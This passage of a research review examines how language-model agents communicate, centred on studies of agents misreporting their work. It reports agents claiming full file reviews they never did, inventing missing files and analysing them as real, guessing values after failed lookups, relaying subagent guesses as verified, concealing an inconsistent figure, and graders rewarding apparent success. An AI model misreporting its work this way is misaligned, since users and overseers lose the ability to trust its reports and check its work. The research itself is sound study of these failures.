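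### More turns within the same budget

If one agent leaves something out, the other could in principle ask for it. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of back-and-forth helps. Each of two players had private information that was hard to put into a short text, such as a photograph, a chess position or a table of people. Each could write 128 tokens in total (a token is a word or part of a word), which the researchers divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Players can always spread the messages of a two-turn exchange over more turns, so extra turns should never hurt. They should help if the players use each answer to decide what to write next.

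The extra turns seldom helped across the five games, with 1,000 examples of each. In the two games in which one player describes an image and the other picks it out of a set, all five models did worse with more turns. They tended to stop too early. In the photograph game, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 available turns on average. The clearest improvement came in a game where the players look for the one person who appears in both of their tables. Even there, a program that named a random person each turn beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro at 16 turns. Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends.

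Eisenstein and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. In the chess game, the agents accepted correct proposals far more often than wrong ones, so they were not just agreeing with each other. Their messages weren't padded either, since in the photograph game they had a higher proportion of content words than the conversations of people who had played a similar game. Those people picked the right photograph 86–91% of the time, using about 60 words per conversation. The comparison is rough because the people spoke aloud, had no word limit and chose from a larger set, but it suggests that the agents' difficulty was choosing what to tell and what to ask.

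In one conversation in the table game, an agent implied something that its own table contradicted. Its partner had asked whether it knew anyone with the star sign Leo. The agent replied that it knew two, one of them at Tesla, and then asked, "Do you know an Ethan who works at Tesla and likes Miles Davis?" As Eisenstein and colleagues note, this strongly implies that Ethan is the Leo at Tesla. In the agent's table, Ethan is a Cancer and the Leo at Tesla is Isabella. The partner answered that it didn't know Ethan but knew "two Leos at Tesla liking Miles Davis, but different names". That reply makes most sense if the partner had taken Ethan for a Leo. It seems to have assumed, as a cooperative listener would, that the question was relevant to what came before, and so formed a false belief.

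The pair found the right person anyway, partly by luck. We can't tell from a single exchange how often agents draw such inferences, and neither the maze nor these games were designed to measure this. A researcher could keep the two tables fixed, change only the order of the partner's sentences, and check whether the other agent's next message changes.

### Filling a gap or asking about it

There is better evidence that an agent can interpret an unclear request when it can see what the request is about. In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, a GPT-4 agent responds to requests for help collecting gems on a grid with keys and locked doors. The 55 requests imitated what a person might ask for, but they came from a fixed list that the researchers had expanded from earlier work, not from someone giving live instructions. Because the requests were in a human style, the results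 may not carry over to messages from other agents.

Two versions of the agent received the same description of the grid, the same advice to consider what the person knows and wants, and 14 worked examples. One version also received the maxims as a way to classify requests. An incomplete request broke the maxim of quantity, one with a false premise broke quality, an irrelevant one broke relation, and an ambiguous one broke manner. The agent was to fill in what an incomplete request left out and ask for clarification in the other three cases.

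The version with the maxims chose 95.3% of the correct actions, compared with 74.7% for the version without them. When the request was "Can you pass me the red keys?" and two red doors blocked the gem, the agent with the maxims fetched two keys, while the other fetched only one. The maxims also cut the average reply from 401 characters to 228. But the agent with the maxims judged three of the 20 clear requests to be incomplete. The paper's first author did all the scoring, so the results depend on one person's judgement.

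The pragmatic prompt didn't improve results as reliably in the building task, probably in part because the builder couldn't see the directors' views. The GPT-4 agent could see the whole grid, so it could count the doors and work out how many keys the person needed. Its prompt also specified when to infer and when to ask, whereas the builders in the original simulator experiments almost never asked for clarification.

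Asking makes sense when a wrong guess would cost more than the question. Suppose an agent gives its preferred reading of a message probability $p$. Acting on a wrong reading costs $D$, and asking costs $c$. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

$$(1-p)\,D > c$$

If the agent is 80% sure and a mistake would waste 20 minutes, asking is worthwhile if the answer takes less than four minutes. At 99%, the limit is 12 seconds. An agent that never notices a second reading has $p = 1$ and will not ask, however quick the answer would be, as happened with the two grok-3 agents and their coordinates.

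*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has the best-known count of such failures. It sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs into 14 types. Not asking for clarification made up 6.8% of the failures, and withholding information 0.85%. (Some summaries give 11.65% and 1.66%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.) These are shares of all labelled failures, so to know how often agents fail to ask when they should, we would also need the number of occasions that called for a question. Withholding is also hard to spot, because an annotator has to notice both that one agent had a fact and that another needed it.

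More recent tests suggest that agents can fail to ask for information they need even when a colleague has it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in which agents had private files and worked for different people or organisations. In the legal tasks, the researchers varied whether the assignment mentioned which colleague had a missing document. Agents usually wrote to colleagues when it did, but otherwise they often contacted no one, although a directory listed everyone available. One agent never contacted the colleague who had an expert's report, and then said it had not reviewed the report because it was "not provided". A reader would naturally infer that nobody could supply it.

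Some agents asked the wrong question, such as asking a colleague to analyse documents that only the requester had. In one case the colleague replied that it didn't have the contract and that the file was probably on the requester's machine. Other colleagues answered by guessing, so the requester had no sign that anything was wrong. Shekkizhar and colleagues set out to identify which failures occur and don't estimate how common each is.

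### What an orchestrator has to write down

The agents in these experiments could reply to each other, but some orchestrators cannot clarify their instructions after sending them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that could not steer its subagents while it waited for each group to finish. The subagents could not coordinate with each other either. In early versions, the lead agent sent short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Lecture slides from UT Austin call this a four-field contract and include a budget and a stopping rule.

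Suppose an orchestrator has read a bug report and writes to a subagent, "Look into the login failures and report back." The table shows an explicit version of this instruction under Anthropic's four headings.

| Part | Explicit message | What the vague message leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find out why users cannot log in after they reset their password. The failures began with release 2.3. | Which failures, and since when |
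| Output | Name the cause with its file and line, and give the steps that reproduce the failure. If you cannot reproduce it, report that instead. | Whether a plausible guess is enough |
| Tools and sources | Read the login code and the test server's logs, and compare them with release 2.2. | Where to look |
| Boundaries | Do not edit any files or open the live database. Another subagent is checking the email service. Stop after 30 minutes. | Whether to attempt a repair, what others are doing and when to give up |

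"The login failures" implies that the reader can tell which failures are meant. Two engineers who had just read the same bug report could, so they could manage with the vague version, but a subagent with an empty context can't. Reading the message cooperatively may make matters worse. A subagent that trusts the orchestrator to have included everything necessary can infer that the live database is not off limits, because the orchestrator would otherwise have mentioned it. The same kind of inference makes "battery low" work so well, but here it leads the subagent to treat an oversight as permission. A literal reader would draw no conclusion either way and might check first.

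The restriction may also have come from the user, in which case the orchestrator has to pass it on. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often changed such limits when they delegated work, dropping, narrowing or widening price ceilings, caps on renewals and requirements for approval.

The explicit message has 78 words instead of eight, which adds roughly 100 tokens. That is very little in a system that uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, according to Anthropic. If a subagent wastes 20,000 tokens when it misreads its task, the longer message saves tokens overall if it prevents more than one misreading per 200 messages.

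Subagents' reports, however, all end up in one context, so ten subagents that each return 2,000 tokens add 20,000 tokens for the orchestrator to read. Anthropic therefore recommends separate contexts for tasks in which a subagent can condense a lot of material into a short summary, such as 50 to 100 tokens from a customer's complete order history. It says this works best when there are clear criteria for what to extract. The output line of a delegation message needs particular care because anything left out of it may never reach the orchestrator.

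### The case for a formal language

Designers could give agents a language in which every term has a fixed meaning, instead of relying on each writer to be explicit. Software agents had such languages long before language models. KQML, from 1994, was meant to give them a universal syntax and semantics, and the later FIPA standards tied the meaning of terms to a shared vocabulary. A rule that the row always comes first would have prevented the coordinate failure in the maze. Programs can also check formal messages and could, for example, reject any delegation without a boundaries field.

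These languages worked only among agents whose designers had all adopted them in the same way. Davidson and colleagues quote a complaint from 1998 that agents from different vendors, and even from different research projects, could not communicate. They expect similar trouble with current standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, because nobody can foresee every situation or force another company's agents to comply. FIPA also assumed that agents would be cooperative and truthful, which is much of what Grice's maxims require.

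Evidence from language model agents suggests that a standard for delivering messages does little unless it also covers their content. Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the standard protocol with a direct relay in some runs and found no systematic difference in results. They recommend structured fields for an agent's capabilities, the origin of its information and what it may disclose. Cemri and colleagues also consider standard message formats insufficient on their own.

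Even well-chosen fields leave something to infer. Suppose a report's field for failed tests contains an empty list. This could mean that every test passed or that none ran, and a reader who assumes that the writer is being informative will probably conclude that they all passed. A designer can fix this by adding a separate value for "not run", but only after noticing the gap. That is feasible for routine messages such as test results and much harder for a task that no one has set before.

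o3's behaviour in the maze suggests a compromise for new tasks. It used ordinary English to define a small notation for that maze, and the weaker agents could then follow it. Such a definition takes a few sentences and requires no prior agreement between vendors. But the agent that writes first has to notice which of its conventions the other agent might not share, and gpt-4.1-mini, which could solve the mazes alone, did not do that.

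## Reports that claim more than the agent did

An orchestrator depends on the subagent's report even when its own instruction was clear. It usually can't see what the subagent read or ran, so if the report claims more than the subagent did, the orchestrator plans its next step around work that was never done. Researchers have checked several thousand agent reports for such claims, but most of those reports were addressed to users, and little of the evidence covers what agents tell each other.

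### Overclaims, hallucinations, lies and omissions

Suppose an orchestrator asks a subagent to check ten files for places where a program writes passwords to its log. The subagent opens six files and finds three such places. The table shows four ways its report could go wrong.

| Report | Name | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| "The program also emails the passwords", which nothing in the files supports | Hallucination | It conflicts with the files or the world |
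| "I read all ten files and found three problems" | Overclaim | It conflicts with the log of the agent's own actions |
| The same words, from an agent that knows it opened six files and wants the reader to think it opened ten | Lie | The agent doesn't believe it and means to mislead |
| "I reviewed the files and found three problems" | Misleading omission | It suggests that the agent read all ten |

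*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts a final response as an overclaim if it asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's context contradicts. This definition doesn't depend on how well the work turned out or on the agent's intent. If an agent opened six of ten files and reports "I read all ten files", that is an overclaim even if the other four contain no problems. The agent may be lying, or it may have lost track of what it had opened.

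A misleading omission works by implicature. An agent asked to review a whole repository might report, "I reviewed the repository and found three issues." Saying "I reviewed part of the repository" would have taken only two more words, so a reader with no reason to think the agent has stopped cooperating concludes that it read everything. The reader will probably also infer that the unmentioned parts are in order. The second inference is the harmful one, because nobody then checks those parts. The agent could cancel both inferences by adding "I opened only the payments folder." In Grice's terms, leaving that out quietly violates the maxim of quantity. A literal listener would not be misled, because it draws no conclusion about files the report doesn't mention.

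A report can suggest that an agent did more than it did even when every statement in it is true. In one report that Smyth and colleagues collected, an agent running on GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. This was true, but compiling a file does not put its text into the agent's context, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules.

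### Five file reviews

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench from five reviews: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files), a check of mathematical proofs (240 files) and a planning brief drawn from a software team's backlog (519 documents). Each prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, so the agent had less excuse for not mentioning unread files. The largest collection filled 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so all of those models had room to read every file in any of the reviews.

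The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their developers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, with 20 runs of each model on each review. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure reading, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool used by the agent or one of its subagents. If an agent left any file untouched, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared its report with the list of touched and untouched files. The judge classified the report as disclosing the gap, omitting it, or explicitly claiming a full review. When the judge classified each report eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the runs. Most disagreements were between omission and explicit overclaim, both of which Smyth and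 colleagues call misleading.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those runs: 52.8% claimed a full review, and another 27.5% didn't mention the untouched files.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review | Misleading, among incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
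| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
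| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |

Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8% of its runs, the lowest share of any model, but did not disclose a gap in another 54%. Counting only false claims, and not omissions, would have ranked it as the most honest of the twelve models.

Many of the gaps between what agents claimed and what they did were large. One Claude Sonnet 5 agent opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. But one Claude Opus 5 agent honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

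The measure of reading is lenient toward the agents. A GPT-5.6-sol agent wrote that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of the lines, and its run still counts as complete. However, Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates describe long and tedious reviews. Shorter tasks would probably produce fewer gaps to misreport. They also developed the reviews mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

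### What the false claims hid

The researchers had planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that had touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that neither claimed a full review nor mentioned the gap missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. The groups had different mixtures of reviews, and some defects were much harder to find than others. Most of the difference is explained by what the agents had read, since they reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

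The counts also show how much a reader should infer from a report that mentions no gap. Even if none of the 366 complete runs mentioned one, the chance that such a report came from a complete run is

$$\frac{366}{366 + 213 + 409} \approx 0.37$$

where 213 is the number of omissions and 409 the number of explicit overclaims. Before seeing the report, a reader who knew how often agents finish these reviews would have put the chance at 32%. Silence about gaps is therefore nearly worthless as evidence here, although a reader who trusts the writer to mention any gap would treat it as proof. An explicit claim to have read everything helps only a little more. If every complete run had made that claim, it would still have been true just 47% of the time.

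### Broken tools and invented files

The agents in OverclaimBench could have finished the job. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what agents report when they can't finish. They sabotaged 200 tasks in fields such as medicine and law, each in one of five ways, and gave them to agents running on 11 models. "Upward" refers to a subordinate misleading a superior, in this case the user.

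The definition of upward deception compares two verdicts. $\Phi$ equals 1 for success and 0 for failure, $g$ is the goal, $R_f$ is the final report and $\tau$ is the full record of what happened. Deception occurs when

$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

so that the task looks finished from the report but not from the record. Despite the name, this requires no intention to deceive.

| What went wrong | What the agent did without telling the user | Average | Range across models |
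|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Gave an answer anyway | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Gave an answer anyway | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, with a similarly named one beside it | Answered from the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | Hid the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| | Wrote the file itself | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
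| The file did not exist | Hid the failure | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| | Wrote the file itself | 45.0% | 0–70% |

In the first three rows, much of the deception again depends on implicature. A user who asks what dose a file gives and gets a number back will assume the number comes from the file. According to the logs, some agents had evidence that it did not. One searched a document for a drug dose, printed "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

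Inventing a file is worse, because the file would look like evidence to another agent that opened it to check the claim. Some agents wrote a medical record or a policy report, saved it under the requested name and then analysed it as if they had downloaded it. Guo and colleagues did not count an invented file if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic, as GPT-5 consistently did.

Guo and colleagues then varied the instructions for three of the models that misled users most. Many tasks had required a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Removing that requirement lowered the share of hidden failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Orchestrators often require a fixed format so that a program can read the reply. If the format has no place for "I could not open the file", an agent can report the failure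 only by breaking the format. Explicitly telling the models not to guess and to report problems also cut the rate, from 63.8% to 25.0%, from 83.3% to 50.0% and from 77.5% to 30.0%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and users don't deliberately sabotage their own tools, so the rates are useful mainly for comparing conditions.

### Reports in ordinary use

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied 435 reports that coding agents wrote in recorded sessions with developers. They compared each report with the work that preceded it and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%).

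They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Only 13 of these misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it had changed. In 69.3% of the claims, the agent had done real work but overstated what it achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

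Claims about unread files may still be common in practice. Yang and colleagues could classify a claim only if a user had noticed a problem. A user notices when a server won't start, but can't easily tell that an agent skipped 46 files.

Checking doesn't prevent such claims if the agent checks the wrong thing. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes trials in which agents had to determine whether a service had met a deadline. In one set of 56 trials, the service missed the deadline 23 times, and agents reported 21 of those as fulfilled. In 20 of those 21 cases, the agent had first looked at the system's state. Sometimes it had seen that the job was submitted successfully, and sometimes that the result had arrived, but too late. If the agent then writes "I checked", that is true, but the reader will infer that the check supported the conclusion.

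### When subagents did the reading

The closest evidence on agents reporting to agents comes from a second experiment by Smyth and colleagues. They repeated the five reviews with three Claude and three GPT models, and either required or forbade the agent to use subagents. Each condition had 600 runs. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
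|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, among all 600 reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports because more reviews were complete. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the user almost never found out. Only 12 reports on delegated reviews mentioned a gap, compared with 66 when the agents worked alone. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose significantly in the Claude family and stayed close to 100% in the GPT family.

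One possible reason is that the orchestrator didn't know about the gap. The Claude models' results suggest this. When they worked alone, every incomplete review either admitted the gap or explicitly claimed full coverage. With subagents, 18 of the 85 incomplete reviews did neither, as one would expect from an orchestrator that had only summaries. Another possible reason is that the remaining gaps were smaller and seemed less worth mentioning.

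The experiment can't settle this because the judge saw only the final report to the user. If a subagent opened 25 of its 40 files and wrote "I read all 40", and the orchestrator repeated the claim, the run counts as an overclaim by the orchestrator. But nothing in the orchestrator's context contradicted the claim, so by the researchers' definition the overclaim belongs to the subagent. Since they recorded the subagents' sessions, they could apply the same method to each subagent's report to find out how often subagents overclaim.

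It is hard to predict whether subagents overstate their work to orchestrators as often as agents do to users. A subagent runs on a similar model with similar training, and an orchestrator's request looks much like a user's, which suggests similar reporting habits. But subagents get smaller assignments and are more likely to finish them, so they have less to misreport.

### Claims passed on without checking

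Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model before release, contains some evidence about the next link, from orchestrator to user. The card includes a review by another model, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to compare a draft of the card with internal records. According to the review, "internal reports and preliminary measurements" suggested that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The draft had not discussed how Opus 5 behaves as an orchestrator. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to add tests with several agents, but it did not report how often Opus 5 relays unverified claims.

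Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a researcher who questioned which model had produced a set of transcripts and had an agent send a subagent to investigate. The subagent could not tell, so it guessed Opus 4.7 and said it was guessing. The agent then told the researcher that Opus 4.7 had generated the transcripts and added "I verified this myself". It had checked only some side details, and the transcripts were from Haiku 4.5.

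The subagent here followed the maxim of quality, but the orchestrator broke it by dropping the caveat. Yang and colleagues found a similar change in a session about missing sound. A subagent said that one component might not be receiving audio, and the final report stated as fact that the component doesn't carry audio. A report can therefore overstate a finding even when the subagent is honest, and the damage can grow if other agents build on the stronger claim.

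In another case from the Opus 4.8 card, the orchestrator started subagents to watch for failing tests and kept telling the user that they were watching, but they had exited without notice. The orchestrator later explained that it had treated "agent spawned" as "agent watching". It also said that such subagents stop after one exchange, even if they report that they are still polling in the background, so a subagent's false assurance may have contributed to the mistake. The orchestrator had also taken silence to mean that there was no bad news, which would be reasonable if a cooperative colleague were still working.

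Both cases come from problems that staff flagged in about 5,600 sessions. They show that these failures happen, but not how often.

### Why agents overclaim

Some agents may make false claims because they lose track of their work. This fits the case of the subagents that had exited, and it may explain the reviews that missed a handful of files. It doesn't fit the agent that opened only one of 240 proofs. If losing track were the main cause, false claims should also cluster among nearly complete reviews, and they don't.

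Agents may also claim to have checked an argument when they have only recognized it as familiar. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single proof that contained a faulty step. Some of the reports that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers' interpretation is that these agents described the proof they expected instead of the one in front of them, but they haven't established the mechanism.

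Guo and colleagues suggest that agents don't take errors seriously enough, because a failed tool call appears as just another line of text with no instruction on how to respond. The large effect of telling agents to report problems supports this explanation, and also shows that many agents could recognise the failure but didn't mention it by default.

The explanation with the widest support is that training rewards apparent success. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the agent's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A grader that reads only the final report can't tell a true claim of completion from a false one, and may prefer both to an honest admission. Suppose a report that looks complete earns 1 point, an honest partial report earns $r$, and a false claim that the grader catches earns nothing. If the grader catches a share $d$ of false claims, a false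 claim pays better than honesty when

$$1 - d > r$$

Catching false claims is difficult even with the full record. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the record and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of them. At that rate, a false claim has a higher expected reward than an honest partial report whenever the honest report's reward is below about 0.40. A version of the checker that followed their classification of common errors caught 87.0%, which lowers the threshold to 0.13.

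Several observations fit this account. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. When Anthropic reviewed about 1.5 million training episodes of Claude Opus 5, the clearest problem was confident final answers that the model's reasoning did not support. In one puzzle, the model decided to guess B, then told the user that B was the only option consistent with the geometry. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions on transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. Some descriptions referred to what a grader would want, sometimes when no grader was present, and some indicated that the model recognized that facts it had invented were false. The descriptions are themselves a model's output, but they suggest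 that at least some false reports come close to lies.

One rare case is hard to read as anything but deliberate concealment. Claude Opus 5 calculated a company's working capital as $3,300, which was not among the answer choices, so it chose $3,600. Its reasoning shows that it left a subtotal out of the reply because the figure would have exposed the inconsistency.

Smyth and colleagues also consider an account in which the grader never accepted a false report. If training tasks were short enough that agents always finished them, doing the work and reporting it done would have earned the same reward every time. An agent that had learned only to report completion would seem fine until it was given a long task. This would explain why tedious reviews produce so many false claims, but so would the reward account, because honest completion takes more work as tasks get longer. To separate the two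 accounts, a developer could train two copies of a model on tasks that are often too long to finish. The grader would see the full record for one copy and only the final report for the other. If only the second copy learned to overclaim, the cause would be the grader's limited view of the work.

Training against overclaiming has worked in some cases. OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 never hid that a requested file did not exist. But it hid that a download tool was missing in 72.5% of cases, and the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. The models may have learned to admit that a task is impossible but not that they stopped early. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the newer model as less likely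 than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. That result comes from Anthropic's automated audit, in which another model plays the user.

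## How a false statement passes from agent to agent

An orchestrator that repeats a subagent's overclaim passes on one false sentence. An agent that uses a false figure in a calculation does more harm, because it produces a second false statement that may look nothing like the first. Later agents can also correct or drop an error, depending largely on whether they have anything to compare it with.

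### A wrong cost figure in a four-agent pipeline

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a pipeline that turns company filings into financial reports. The first agent, the researcher, extracts figures from the filings. An analyst then computes changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into a report of 300–500 words, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Each later agent sees only the previous agent's output, not the filings.

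The 140 questions came from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with exact numerical answers. After the researcher finished, a program altered two or three numbers in its output for each question, 346 in total, shifting amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. Two detectors then looked for the errors in each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the sources, and the other was a program that compared the numbers with the reference answers, passages from the filings and the researcher's unaltered output.

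| Agent | An example error at this stage | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion (correct: $63.1 billion) | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3% from the previous year | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" because of supply chain disruptions | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
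| Reviewer | The analysis is well structured and its reasoning is sound | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the paper's Boeing example, a rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, the true $63.1 billion was a fall of about 4%, so the writer explained a rise that never happened. None of the later agents had to malfunction for this to happen. The analyst assumed, as a cooperative reader would, that the researcher had evidence for its figure. The reviewer approved the text for consistency, but a reader may well think it had checked the figures.

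GPT-4o's detection rate fell most at the first handoff, where raw figures turn into calculations. A stronger model would catch more errors but still miss some. Singh and Pawar had four other models check the researcher's output, where the errors were easiest to find, and the models caught between 51.4% and 87.0% of them. They caught 71–98% of the false percentages but only 49–86% of the false dollar amounts. A large company's costs can be overstated by 15% and still look normal, so an auditor without the filing has little basis for questioning them. The paper gives no false alarm rate for these models either, so a high detection rate could just mean that a model questions most numbers.

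### Errors that drop out of the text

Neither detector found 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final reports. Singh and Pawar describe these errors as having survived undetected, but some may no longer have been in the text. In a later experiment without checks, they found the planted number still in the text in 96.8% of cases after the researcher, 92.2% after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% after the reviewer. That pipeline ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the first one on GPT-4o-mini, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a writer limited to 500 words has to leave out many figures, which probably explains some of the fall in detection.

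The presence figures may also miss errors that still distort a report. They appear to come from a search for the planted number, with a tolerance of 2%. If so, a report that left out the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise would count as free of the error. The paper's main argument is that errors change form, but this measure tracks only the original form. A better test would run the pipeline twice, with and without the planted number, and compare the two reports' conclusions.

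### A check at every handoff

The later experiment compared three versions of the pipeline. The first had no checks. The second used a program to compare the numbers in the finished report with reference values. The third ran the same program at each of the three handoffs, marking any false number and adding an instruction for the next agent to use the correct one.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
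|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. However, the end check could only record errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The 2.3-point difference between the first two columns must therefore be chance variation between runs. The checks in the third column came earlier than those in the second and also led to corrections, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

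To isolate the effect of timing, the end check would need the same power to correct as the early checks, for example by sending the report back to the writer with the right numbers. Early checks might well still do better. After the first handoff, the Boeing error can be fixed by changing one figure. At the end, someone has to correct the figure, the growth rate, the direction of the change and the explanation for it. A writer that replaced only the figure would produce a report that contradicts itself. This is a good reason to check early, but the 42-point gap doesn't measure how much checking early helps.

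It is also uncertain how much the checks reduce report quality. Singh and Pawar put the loss at 0.51 points relative to the pipeline with the end check, but it is 0.23 relative to the pipeline with no check. Both comparison pipelines produced their reports in the same way, so the 0.28-point difference between them must be noise. Some loss is plausible, because in 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agents dropped the false number but did not pass on the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The quality score measured only internal consistency, so removing a false figure earned no credit.

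A check would rarely do this well in practice. The program had reference values to compare with, and it wrongly rejected a correct number only once in 266 interventions. A company that wants such a check needs source documents that a program can search. Even then, errors of less than about 5% would probably be harder to catch, because the program treated numbers within 2% of each other as equal. Checking statements without numbers would require another method.

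### Why three checks caught little more than one

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for how many errors get through. If $s_k$ is the share of errors that escape the check at handoff $k$, the share that escapes all three is

$$s_1 s_2 s_3 = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

This multiplication is valid only if each rate is a share of the errors that the earlier checks missed. But the rates in the paper are shares of all 346 planted errors, including those that an earlier check had already caught.

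The first check caught 261 errors and missed 85. The second and third checks caught only five of those 85, or 6%, whereas the formula predicts 57%. As a result, 23.1% of all the errors passed every check, more than twice the predicted 10.6%.

The first check had already flagged at least 174 of the 179 errors that the second check flagged. It had marked about three quarters of the errors, but the planted number was still in 70.2% of the analyst's outputs, where the second check flagged it again. The other two checks tended to miss the same errors as the first, probably because all three used the same program. If the program couldn't match "71200" in a table to "$71.2 billion" in its reference list, it was likely to fail again at the next handoff.

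The paper compares its formula's 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that remained in the final reports, and attributes the gap to rounding and changes of format. This comparison makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Eighty errors passed every check, but only 56 were in the final reports, so at least 24 disappeared without any check catching them. The formula doesn't account for these losses, which happened to bring the final figure closer to 10.6%.

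The third check's escape rate of 89.3% is misleading for a similar reason. Singh and Pawar take it to mean that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative. But only 24.6% of the planted numbers were still in the text when the third check ran, so it could not have caught much more than that share. The 10.7% it caught would be more than two fifths of those remaining.

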